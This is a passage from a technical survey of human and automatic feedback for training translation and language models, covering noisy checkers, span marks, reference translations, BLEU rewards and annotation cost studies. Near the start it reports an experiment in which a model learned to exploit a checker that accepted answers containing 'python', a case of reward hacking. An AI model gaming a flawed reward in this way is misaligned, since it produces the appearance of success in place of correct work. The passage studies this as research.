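where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. As long as $J$ is positive, random errors mostly slow learning down. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues with $J$ at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for an accurate checker. The difference between the two kinds of error is modest, perhaps because a false rejection in this kind of training lowers the probability of a correct answer, whereas a missing mark in the weighted likelihood does nothing.

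Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems using a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Because training rewarded the word instead of correct arithmetic, the model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. When the word triggered the error only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

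The way errors cluster also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems with an algorithm that compares several answers to each problem. When they reversed the verdicts on every answer to 10% of the problems, the best validation score was 0.891, close to the 0.900 without noise. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual answers lowered it to 0.864, though they ran this version only twice. Reversing every verdict on a problem inverts the comparison, but the correct comparisons on other problems outweigh it. Scattered errors mix good and bad answers within the same comparison.

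The false marks in the 2018 experiments had no pattern for the model to exploit. If readers regularly endorse one kind of mistake, a false-mark rate of 10% could lower scores by much more than the 0.3 to 0.7 points in the table.

### Judgements on unfinished translations

Petrushkov and colleagues designed their method for feedback that arrives long after the translation. Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler (2018), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation*, simulated a user who judges a translation while the system is still producing it. The system translates from left to right and pauses when its average entropy rises well above the usual level. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The simulated user then rates the text so far from 0 to 1, and the system immediately updates its parameters. If the rating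 is 0.8 or more, the system keeps that text and continues from there, so a high rating works as an endorsement of the opening.

The rating was a chrF score, which measured the overlap in short character sequences between the partial translation and an equally long piece of the reference. Lam and colleagues adapted a French–English system from parliamentary debates to news commentary, using about 10,000 sentences once each. BLEU rose from 24.77 to 26.95, compared with only 25.32 for a method that uses one rating per finished sentence, from *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017). The interactive system received about five ratings per sentence, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of feedback rather than from where the feedback was placed.

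Asking for ratings only at uncertain points greatly reduced the amount of feedback. The system requested about 16 ratings per sentence in its most demanding setting and about 5 in its least demanding. The reduction lowered validation BLEU from 25.54 to 25.07, while chrF rose slightly.

A person would be unlikely to give ratings like these. In one example, the simulated user gave 0.8823 to a translation that ended in "the us" where the reference had "the united states". Lam and colleagues left experiments with real users, and a suitable interface, to future work.

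A year later, Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2019), in *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation*, replaced the ratings with simple edits. The simulated user kept or deleted each word the system was uncertain about. In a second version, the user corrected wrong words instead of deleting them. A kept or substituted word earned a reward of 0.5 and a deleted word −0.1. Words without feedback received a small random reward averaging 0.1, so the method treated them as weakly approved, whereas Petrushkov and colleagues had ignored unmarked words. In the system's next attempt, kept words stayed in place and deleted words could not return to the same position.

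The systems trained on fewer than 19,000 sentences per language pair. The table's last column gives the average number of edits per sentence, first for French–English and then for German–English.

| Feedback | BLEU, French–English | BLEU, German–English | Edits per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.70 | 22.66 | – |
| Keep and delete | 28.16 | 25.28 | 13.7 / 13.1 |
| Keep and substitute | 28.52 | 26.91 | 7.4 / 7.7 |
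| Reference translations | 29.10 | 27.40 | – |

Keep and delete feedback alone recovered 79% of the gain from reference translations in French–English and 55% in German–English, measured from the system before any training on the new domain. By the same measure, the chunk marks of Petrushkov and colleagues recovered 46% in German–English and 62% in English–Spanish. The comparison is rough because the data differ and because keep and delete feedback gave the system more guidance, with each deletion leading to a new attempt and another round of feedback.

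The saving in effort is less clear. Thirteen clicks are a lot for a 23-word sentence, and the user would also have to read roughly three partial versions of it. Substitution nearly halves the number of edits, but each one requires the user to think of a better word, so counting edits doesn't show which method would be quicker for a person.

One German sentence shows how a negative mark can backfire. The simulated user deleted "amount", a good translation, because the reference had "quantity". The system then produced "volume" and finally "supply", both of which were worse. Lam and colleagues explain that an update against one word also lowers the probability of words with similar meanings. Deleting "amount" therefore made "quantity" less likely too.

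## What goes wrong with fixed reference outputs

The experiments with simulated marks used references to train the strongest system, to score every system, and to generate the marks. Petrushkov and colleagues conceded that such marks are "not practically useful", because anyone who can produce them already has a human translation. That person could train on the translation directly, which worked better than marks in the paper's tests. Human marks are therefore worth collecting only if references are too expensive or work badly for these purposes.

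The effect of a defect in a reference depends on how the reference is used. A model trained on a clumsy reference learns to write clumsily. If the same reference is used for scoring, better wording loses points, and if a program uses it to mark words, the program rejects correct ones.

### One reference for many correct outputs

Kreutzer and colleagues compared simulated marks with the marks of human annotators on English–German translations of TED talks. One source sentence was "He killed 63 percent of the Hazara population":

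| | Text |
|---|---|
| System | Er starb 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara. |
| Reference | Er tötete 63% der Hazara-Bevölkerung. |

The system's verb is wrong, since "starb" means "died". But the simulation also rejects the phrase for "Hazara population", because the reference has the compound "Hazara-Bevölkerung" and the system wrote the two nouns separately and in the other order. Kreutzer and colleagues consider the phrase a valid translation, though they note that a small word is missing after "Bevölkerung". "Prozent" is also correct but doesn't match the percent sign in the reference. Word matching would reject at least four of the seven words, although only the verb is clearly mistranslated.

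This problem is worse when the reference is a freer translation. For "Each year, it sends up a new generation of shoots", the German reference means that new shoots grow every year. Only three of the nine words in the system's literal translation, "Jedes", "Jahr" and "neue", also occur in the reference.

The human annotators were much more lenient than a program that looks for differences from the reference. Such a program would find fault with nearly every sentence, because Kreutzer and colleagues had removed those in which the system's output was identical to the reference. The annotators marked no errors in 273 sentences, 26% of those they annotated. Some of these probably contain errors they missed, but many must be good translations that happen to differ from the reference.

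If rejected words get a weight of zero, false rejections do no more harm than the deleted marks did, but if the weight is negative, training makes correct words such as "Prozent" less likely. Word matching also rarely endorses a bad word, but a tired reader may well do so. Simulated marks therefore reject too many correct words and underestimate how often annotators endorse bad ones.

### References the model cannot reach

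Some references contain information that is not in the system's input. One English speaker says "It was a thick forest", and the German reference adds that the forest was on the island. Another says "I am a nomadic artist", and the reference uses the feminine form of "artist", although nothing in the sentence reveals the speaker's gender. A model trained on such references learns to add details that its input doesn't contain.

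A system may also be unable to produce the reference because of how it builds its output. *Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models* (Chiang, 2012) studied the kind of translation system that preceded neural networks. These systems assembled a translation from rules that each turned a phrase in one language into a phrase in the other. Training adjusted the weights that determined which rules to use.

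Chiang's example is an Arabic sentence that literally means "A piece of a salted biscuit, a 'pretzel,' blocked his throat." The reference translation is "A pretzel, a salted biscuit, became lodged in his throat." This is accurate, but it rearranges the sentence in a way that was hard for such systems to model. A system could still produce exactly these words using two wrong rules, one translating the Arabic for "blocked piece of" as "a pretzel" and the other translating "pretzel" as "became lodged in". Training towards the reference would strengthen both rules, which would then cause errors in other sentences.

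Chiang's solution was to train towards a "hope" output, one that the system can produce without much strain and that is also close to the reference. It is the candidate $d$ that maximizes

$$s(d) + \mu\,\ell(d), \qquad \mu < 0$$

Here $s(d)$ is the system's own score for this way of building the translation, and $\ell(d)$ is the loss, which measures how much worse the result is than the reference on a version of BLEU adapted to single sentences. The parameter $\mu$ sets how much closeness to the reference counts. With invented scores, the choice could look like this, with the winner in each of the last three columns in bold:

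| Candidate | $s(d)$ | $\ell(d)$ | $\mu=-0.2$ | $\mu=-1$ | $\mu=-5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's first choice, a poor translation | −36 | 7 | **−37.4** | −43 | −71 |
| The literal translation | −38 | 3 | −38.6 | **−41** | −53 |
| The reference, built with wrong rules | −45 | 0 | −45 | −45 | **−45** |

If $\mu$ is close to zero, the system trains towards the output it already produces, and if $\mu$ is strongly negative, it trains towards the reference regardless of how it produces it. In Chiang's Arabic–English experiments, strongly negative values gave better translations early in training but worse ones at the end, so the output with the highest BLEU score was not the best target.

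For each sentence, Chiang also picked a "fear" output, which the system scored highly but which was far from the reference. He then moved the weights away from the fear output and towards the hope output. The two form something like a preference pair, with both outputs coming from the model itself.

A modern language model can in principle produce any reference, since it gives every text some probability, but a reference can still be very unlikely. Imitation changes the model most where the target is least likely. Endorsements avoid this problem because people can endorse only what the model has written. An endorsed output is in effect a hope output chosen by a reader rather than by a formula.

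### References worse than the model's output

Imitation can't be expected to make a model better than its targets, and translation systems have started to catch up with theirs. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared human references with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The test sentences came from FLORES-200, a collection with a reputation for quality, with 2,009 for each direction between English and five other languages. Two large scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated each translation against the source sentence without seeing the reference. The table gives the share of model translations that scored higher than the reference.

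| Direction | System | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | ALMA | 73% | 60% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| From English | ALMA | 42% | 35% |
| From English | GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

The figures for translation into English overstate how flawed the references are. The English sentences in FLORES-200 are the originals, and translators produced the other versions from them. This probably explains Xu and colleagues' example of a flawed reference. The English reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", while the Chinese spells out that the CEP is Haiti's provisional electoral council. GPT-4 kept the explanation and so appeared to beat the reference, but the translator into Chinese had most likely added it. Translation from English is a fairer test. The systems scored higher than the references on 35% to 49% of sentences in that direction, which is still a lot for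 texts that developers treat as correct. All these figures depend on automatic scores, and the two scoring models' results differ by up to 25 percentage points.

Poor references also distort evaluation. Human translators tend to stay close to the structure of the source, which gives their text a style called translationese. The experiments in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) included systems that produce less of it. With ordinary human translations as references, BLEU ranked these systems in a different order than human raters did. Paraphrasing the references as freely as possible improved agreement with human ratings for every metric tested. References that favoured stilted text may therefore have led researchers to discard methods that worked.

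*Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) cites evidence that the uneven quality of references also biases people who judge translations with a reference in front of them. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect a related effect in their own results, where systems trained on human corrections probably scored lower than they deserved because their wording had moved away from that of the references.

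### A fixed text and a changing model

A reference is written before training begins, so it can't address the errors a model makes later. Fine-tuning makes this worse because the model predicts each word from the reference's earlier words, and its own mistakes never appear in the input. Training lowers the probability of a particular mistake only by raising the probability of the reference.

Xu and colleagues tried to fill the gap with errors from strong systems. For each sentence they had three translations, from GPT-4, ALMA and the reference. The two scoring models picked the best, $y_w$, and the worst, $y_l$, and ALMA then trained on the loss

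$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The first term resembles DPO without the frozen reference model. The second is ordinary imitation of the better translation. The table shows average KIWI-XXL scores on separate test sets.

| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA) | 82.7 | 81.5 |
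| Imitating the best translation | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| Both terms | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| Both terms, with artificial errors | 83.1 | 82.2 |
| Human references, for comparison | 83.5 | 80.1 |

Training the model only to imitate the best available translations, instead of the references, hardly helped. Its translations from English improved clearly when it also learned what to avoid, but DPO, which compares translations without the imitation term, did not help at all. Xu and colleagues also tested artificial errors, making the worse translation by randomly deleting and swapping words in the better one. The model learned much less from these errors than from the small faults in real systems' translations. This is encouraging for human marks, because they concern real faults.

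Xu and colleagues had also used KIWI-XXL to help choose the training pairs, so they asked four bilingual people to rate 400 Chinese-to-English translations. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6.

A reference used as a scoring key is less rigid than one used as a training target, since a program can compare any new output with it. But a new habit lowers the score only by reducing overlap with the reference, and the reduction may be tiny. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) trained small chat models by reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward. One of the trained models began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1% of the references. In a 200-word answer, one extra word lowers the share of matching words by about half a percent, so the reward did almost nothing to stop the habit. Models trained with an ordinary reward model picked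 up "Sure!" in the same way, so references were not the only cause. A person who read a few dozen answers would notice either habit and could mark it.

### What references show and marks cannot

The strongest argument for references is that they show what is missing. In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, the system left out "ordinarily" when it translated "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife". An annotator can't mark a missing word, and may find every word in the output acceptable. The reference begins with "Normalerweise", so a model that trains on it learns to include the word. Marks can't show wrong word order properly either. When annotators were asked afterwards how to improve the marking tool, they requested a way to mark missing parts and passages that needed reordering.

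Endorsements of spans can't show what a reply leaves out, which is a serious limit for longer answers. A reply about a medicine could omit a dangerous interaction even though every sentence in it is true, and a reader would be right to endorse each span. A thumbs-down on the whole reply would record that something is wrong. Combined with endorsements of every span, it would suggest an omission, but not what to add.

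References also help because their writers translate from the source without seeing the model's output, so they can't inherit its mistakes as people who mark or edit that output can. In one talk, the system turned the name of a program, "cadnano", into "Caboano". People who corrected that translation left the wrong name in place, perhaps because it looked plausible in a fluent sentence, but the reference has the right name.

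References are also reusable. A mark applies to one output, so for each new output a person has to read again or a reward model has to generalize from old marks. A program can score millions of new outputs against the same reference with very little compute. Chang and colleagues report that BLEU was up to 48 times as fast as an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

### References as rewards for open-ended answers

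Chang and colleagues found that matching answers against references worked surprisingly well even for requests such as those for advice, where two good answers may share few words, unlike two good translations of a sentence, which usually share many. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two answers from unnamed models. Other language models wrote references for these prompts, and the researchers checked how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

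| Rule for predicting the user's choice | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Higher BLEU, one reference from a very small model | 60.9% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| Higher BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 75.6% for the largest reward model. One reference from a strong model was enough to reach over 72%, so the quality of the reference mattered more than the number of references. References much longer than the answers worked less well. BLEU did poorly in mathematics, where correct answers can take many equivalent forms. It seems to work in other areas because good answers to the same prompt share facts and formatting. In one example, about the world's population in 2000, the better answer and the reference both gave 6.1 billion.

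Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a training reward. For each of 5,000 prompts, the model wrote eight answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The prompts came from a pool in which people had written 45% of the references and language models the rest. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks, as judged by an AI model.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
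|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU against the references as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The second and third rows use the same references in different ways. Both Qwen models improved more when their outputs were scored against the references than when they were trained to imitate the references, while Llama improved slightly more from imitation. Scoring lets the model use its own wording, which could explain the Qwen results, but Chang and colleagues warn that the two kinds of training are hard to compare fairly. Random rewards helped little or not at all, so the gains came from the references.

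Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the Qwen 7B models, without knowing which model had written which answer. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better than or tied with the other's in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

A more flexible use of references is to show them to an AI judge. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of answer pairs with human verdicts. With a carefully written prompt, the judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 79.1% when they also saw an answer by GPT-4o and were told to check facts against it and discourage content that went beyond it. Weak judges gained most. The weakest improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while one of the strongest went only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Agreement averaged at most 74.8% with earlier prompts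 that included a reference but gave less guidance on using it.

Shi and colleagues used such judges for training. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote references for 60,000 prompts at a cost of about $40. Llama 3 8B first imitated these texts. It then wrote five new answers to each prompt and compared them with one another, and DPO trained it on the best and worst. The pairs were on-policy at the start of this stage, which avoids the problem of a fixed text to some extent. Two AI-judged benchmarks gave these scores:

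| Training of Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Then DPO, pairs chosen by word overlap (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| Then DPO, the model as judge without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Then DPO, the model as judge with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| Then DPO, pairs chosen by a reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 |

References helped at both stages, and using them worked about as well as using a reward model that needed its own training data. But about 70% of the gain from DPO remained when the judge saw no references. Word overlap did much worse than the reward model here, whereas Chang and colleagues found the two nearly equal. The results may differ because this model had already imitated the references, so it had less to learn from overlap with them.

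A mediocre reference can help a judge even when it is a poor text to imitate. With references from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the AlpacaEval score after imitation dropped from 53.9 to 28.7, but judging with these references still beat judging without them by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

The scores are weaker evidence of human preferences than they seem, because AI systems both wrote the references and judged the outcome. A model that copies DeepSeek-V3's style could gain points with a judge that favors this style. The method also needs a stronger model to write the references, and the developer of the most capable model doesn't have one. In a small case study, Shi and colleagues found that references edited by people improved the accuracy of even the strongest judges they tested. For the most capable models, people would again have to write or edit the references, which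 would cost far more than $40 for 60,000.

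## Timed annotation studies: what marking costs and how far annotators agree

Marking text is an alternative to writing expensive references only if it is much faster. Kreutzer and colleagues timed ten people as they marked errors in some machine translations and corrected others, and then trained a translation system on each kind of feedback.

### Marking compared with correcting

The annotators were native German speakers with advanced English, most of them students of translation or interpreting. Each worked on 300 sentences from TED talks that a system had translated into German. They corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for each of the last 100.

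Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. The estimated difference was 42 seconds per sentence in a statistical model that allowed for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths.

| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Sentences left as they were | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.201 | 0.542 |
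| Agreement of annotators with themselves (alpha) | 0.522 | 0.820 |

The study found that marking reduced time, which is what a developer pays for, by a factor of 5, and clicks and keystrokes by a factor of 20. The paper nevertheless concludes that marking took "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which would mean a saving of about a thousandfold.

Correcting took five times as long as marking, but annotators also changed more than twice as many words as they marked, so correcting took less than two and a half times as long per word. Some of the changes were unnecessary. In the translation of "It was a thick forest", one annotator replaced an unsuitable word for "thick" but also reworded the beginning, which was already correct. Everyone also did the corrections first, so practice may have sped up the marking. On the other hand, the researchers had asked annotators not to use dictionaries,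 which probably saved more time on correcting than on marking.

When they had a choice, annotators marked 61.9% of sentences and corrected the rest. Yet 60% of them said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. Pay may explain this, because everyone received €100 however long the work took, so marking raised their hourly rate. The policy they described most often was to mark wrong words and to correct sentences with missing or misplaced ones. But different annotators chose the same method for a sentence no more often than by chance.

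### What alpha measures

The agreement figures in the table are values of Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure that corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical judgements, $D_o$ is usually the average squared difference between two annotators' values for the same item. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two values in the data, whichever items they belong to. Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if their values for the same item are no closer than values picked at random.

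Suppose one annotator marks 0%, 20% and 40% of the words in three sentences, and another marks 0%, 40% and 20%. The squared differences are 0, 0.04 and 0.04, so their mean, $D_o$, is about 0.027. The six values form 15 pairs with an average squared difference of 0.064, so alpha is 1 − 0.027/0.064, or about 0.58.

Kreutzer and colleagues compared both methods on one scale, the percentage of words that an annotator marked or changed in each sentence. Their alpha therefore doesn't show whether annotators marked the same words. Two people who each mark two words in a sentence agree perfectly by this measure, even if they mark different ones. The low value of 0.201 means annotators differed in how much they marked.

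Annotators were also inconsistent with themselves. When they marked the same sentences again, alpha was only 0.522. Sparse marking may have lowered both values. If most sentences have few marks, $D_e$ is small, and a difference of one or two words changes alpha a lot. Also, only 15 sentences were repeated.

### How little the location of the marks added

Kreutzer and colleagues had about 1,040 training sentences with each kind of feedback. They fine-tuned the system on the marks with the weighted likelihood, using two sets of weights. One gave unmarked words a weight of 1 and marked errors a weight of 0, as Petrushkov and colleagues had done. The other used +0.5 and −0.5, so that training also made the marked errors less probable.

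The table shows three scores based on human references. TER measures how much editing is needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. METEOR resembles BLEU but also gives credit for related word forms and paraphrases.

| Training | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
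| Marks, weights 1 and 0 | 24.4 | 57.5 | 44.0 |
| Marks, weights +0.5 and −0.5 | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| Marks reduced to one score per sentence | 24.5 | 57.6 | 43.8 |

A fifth of the corrections took about as much effort as all of the marks. At equal effort, marks gave better results on BLEU and TER and the same result on METEOR. Marks became more efficient than corrections only after about 5.5 hours of total annotation.

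For the last row, the researchers gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked. This removed all information about where the errors were but lowered BLEU by only 0.1. Location accounted for about a seventh of the total gain in BLEU, a sixth in TER and a quarter in METEOR. Random marks did clearly worse than human ones, but they lack information about sentence quality as well as error location. The comparison with sentence scores suggests that the human marks helped mostly by distinguishing good sentences from bad ones.

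This benefit from location is much smaller than the 0.7 and 2.6 BLEU points in the simulations by Petrushkov and colleagues. Those simulations used hundreds of thousands of sentences, and the thousand or so in this study may be too few to learn much from individual words. Locating errors is also less useful in a single sentence than it would be in a long chatbot answer. The study had no self-training run for comparison, so part of the gain from sentence scores may have come from training on the system's own translations.

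The result doesn't show that a thumbs-up would have worked as well. The sentence scores were finer than a yes or no, and they came from marks, so someone still had to read each sentence and pick out the wrong words. A person who gave a quick verdict without marking anything might be less accurate.

The gains were modest. Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each trained system with the original system's translations of the same sentences, excluding any that were identical. They preferred the system trained on marks in 43.0% of cases and the original in 36.4%. For the system trained on corrections, the figures were 49.1% and 34.7%. The system trained on corrections therefore had the larger lead over the original, although the two trained systems had the same BLEU score.

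### Comparing, commenting and writing

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) timed three ways of giving feedback on whole responses, which were summaries of Reddit posts. Experienced annotators chose the better of two summaries, wrote a comment on the main weakness of a third, and wrote an ideal summary.

| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
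| Choose the better of two summaries | 61.5 seconds |
| Write a comment on a summary | 182.5 seconds |
| Write a summary | 195.5 seconds |

Writing a summary took about three times as long as comparing two. The true ratio is probably higher, because the researchers excluded times below 20 seconds, which would mostly be comparisons, and times above seven minutes, which would mostly be writing. Writing a comment was only slightly faster than writing a summary, but the summaries were limited to 48 tokens, or around 35 words. Commenting on a long report would be much faster than rewriting it.

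Annotators did not agree very closely on comparisons either. Pairs of annotators chose the same summary 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Scheurer and colleagues did not time span marks, but CH-Wang and colleagues found that adding marks and reasons to a preference took only 9% longer than giving the preference alone. In translation, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking two outputs side by side costs about a third less than the most detailed form of marking.

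### Error marks in translation evaluation

The detailed form is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Trained experts mark every error in a translation and give each one a severity and a category, such as grammar or mistranslation. A common formula turns the marks into a score:

$$\text{score} = -5 \cdot (\text{major errors}) - 1 \cdot (\text{minor errors})$$

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduces ESA, a simpler scheme that drops MQM's error categories. Annotators mark errors as major or minor, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. The paper tests both schemes on English–German translations from the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Annotators' median times per passage averaged 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM.

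ESA saves proportionally more money than time, because the MQM experts earned twice as much per hour as the translators and bilingual speakers who used ESA. By these figures, an ESA passage costs about a third as much as an MQM one. The two groups also differed in training, so dropping the error categories may not explain all of the time difference.

It makes sense to collect an overall score as well as the marks. In the first ESA run, the overall score had a correlation of 0.227 with the judgements of the WMT experts, who had annotated the same translations earlier. A score computed from the ESA marks alone had a correlation of 0.170. Annotators apparently consider things in their overall score that they don't mark.

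### Most of the time goes into reading

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between the time spent on a passage and its number of ESA marks, which suggests that each mark adds little time. Time had a stronger but still weak correlation with the length of the translation (0.19), which fits the idea that annotators spend most of their time reading and deciding.

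Zouhar and colleagues also tried to shorten the search for errors by having GPT-4 mark likely ones in advance. Annotators then deleted, moved or added marks before giving their score. The average time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, but the number of marks per passage rose from 0.45 to 1.63. The reported fall in time per mark, from 71 to 31 seconds, is therefore mostly due to the extra marks, some of which were found by GPT-4 rather than the annotators. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), showing experts automatic marks saved 12% of their time for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German.

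A better tool can save about as much time. In *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), ten bilingual people used ESA in two interfaces. An item took 145 seconds in the older interface and 124 in the new one, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The WMT evaluation for 2026 uses the new interface.

Longer texts cost more to annotate. For *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) hired crowdworkers to mark errors in texts of about 118 words, such as weather forecasts and football reports. Each text took 129 seconds and cost about 50 cents, far more than with an AI annotator.

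Careless work can raise the cost of usable annotations. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a marking project with 124 crowdworkers and 496 short texts that cost nearly £800, including trial runs. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. If all workers had done the same amount and a developer kept only the marks from those who passed, each usable annotation would cost about four times as much.

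The advantage of marking over correcting should also shrink as models improve, because an annotator who finds little to correct is mostly reading. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) gives an example from a different task, correcting automatic grammatical analyses of medieval Latin. Over nine rounds, with the system retrained as corrections accumulated, the time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50, and the share of words that needed correction fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%. Some of the gain may reflect practice, but the time needed for correction clearly isn't fixed.

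Annotators also find fewer errors to mark as models improve. In the study by Zouhar and Kocmi, annotators using the new interface found 6.5 errors per item in the worst system's translations but only 0.5 in the best system's. When a system is good, annotators spend most of their reading time on text they judge acceptable and leave unmarked. An endorsement would record that judgement. It is still unclear how long careful endorsement takes, because annotators in these translation studies marked only errors.

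### Why annotators mark different spans

Agreement on spans is harder to measure than agreement on labels. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls span marking a unitizing task, because annotators decide where each span begins and ends as well as whether to mark anything. Kasner and colleagues explain that common measures such as Cohen's kappa need a fixed list of items that everyone labels. The team uses gamma, which finds the best match between two annotators' marks and then penalizes differences in position and category. Gamma is undefined when one annotator has marked nothing.

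A simpler measure is the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks the two people made. Riley and colleagues computed it over characters, with half credit when two experts marked the same character but gave different severities. Professional translators working independently scored only 0.31 to 0.35.

Such a low score can arise without any difference of opinion. Suppose a text has $N$ errors that both annotators would recognise if someone pointed them out, but each annotator marks any given error with probability $p$, independently of the other. Each makes about $pN$ marks, and they share about $p^2N$, so

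$$F_1 \approx \frac{2p^2N}{pN + pN} = p$$

With $p = \frac{1}{3}$, the score is about 0.33. Annotators who mark everything they object to would get the same score if they shared only a third of their objections, so the marks alone can't show whether annotators disagree or left some objections unmarked.

### Telling missed errors from disputed ones

Showing each annotator the other's marks can separate oversight from disagreement. Annotators would delete none of the marks if they had only overlooked the errors the other found, and about two-thirds if they had already marked everything they objected to.

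Riley and colleagues ran this kind of test with professional translators, who reviewed earlier marks without knowing who had made them. The table shows the results per 100 earlier marks, first for Chinese–English and then for English–German.

| | Their own marks | Another person's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81 / 83 | 62 / 67 |
| Changed | 8 / 6 | 13 / 12 |
| Deleted | 11 / 10 | 25 / 21 |
| New marks added | 30 / 41 | 59 / 55 |

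Reviewers deleted between a fifth and a quarter of another person's marks, a rate much closer to the prediction for incomplete marking. They added more than twice as many marks as they deleted. Even when reviewing their own work, they found many errors they had missed the first time.

Some reviewers may have kept marks they disagreed with, out of politeness or haste. To check, the researchers planted false error marks in one document per language pair. Reviewers deleted 82% of them in Chinese–English and 71% in English–German. If reviewers kept other people's mistaken marks as often as they kept the planted ones, the true share of disputed marks would be about 30% in both language pairs, still less than half the share expected if dispute alone explained the disagreement between annotators.

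Agreement between the experts rose only to an F1 of between 0.36 and 0.39 when both sides of the comparison had been reviewed. The experts may still have missed many errors, chosen different span boundaries or had different standards. A better test would ask reviewers for an explicit yes or no on every mark another person made, because leaving a mark in place doesn't prove that the reviewer agrees with it.

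Another test is to plant indisputable errors in the translation itself. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". MQM experts marked the nonsense in 76% of cases and ESA annotators in only 56%. However, the ESA annotators gave the original a higher score than the damaged version in 86% of cases, so they seem to have noticed many errors that they didn't mark.

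The same study has weaker evidence that annotators left errors unmarked. ESA annotators made 0.45 marks per passage, compared with 3.37 for the WMT experts. The experts' marks covered 93% of the ESA marks, while the ESA marks covered only 29% of the experts'. These figures suggest that the ESA annotators found a subset of the errors the experts found, but a single shared character counted as a match, and people who mark a lot will overlap with others by chance. A passage with no marks to cover also counted as fully covered. The experts left about 31% of passages unmarked, so those passages alone could account for the 29%.

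Having annotators repeat a task helps to separate differences of opinion from chance. When MQM annotators marked the same translations again two months later, only 29% of the errors overlapped with those they had marked before. Their standards may have changed in that time, but probably not enough to explain so little overlap.

Crowdworkers can have the opposite problem and mark too much, which was common in the project that *Real-World Summarization* describes. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 marks by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, and judged 49 correct and 31 incorrect. In most of the other cases, the crowdworker had found a problem but chosen the wrong category for it. Low agreement in such data partly reflects false marks, which a developer can't fix by collecting more marks from the same people.

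### What this means for training

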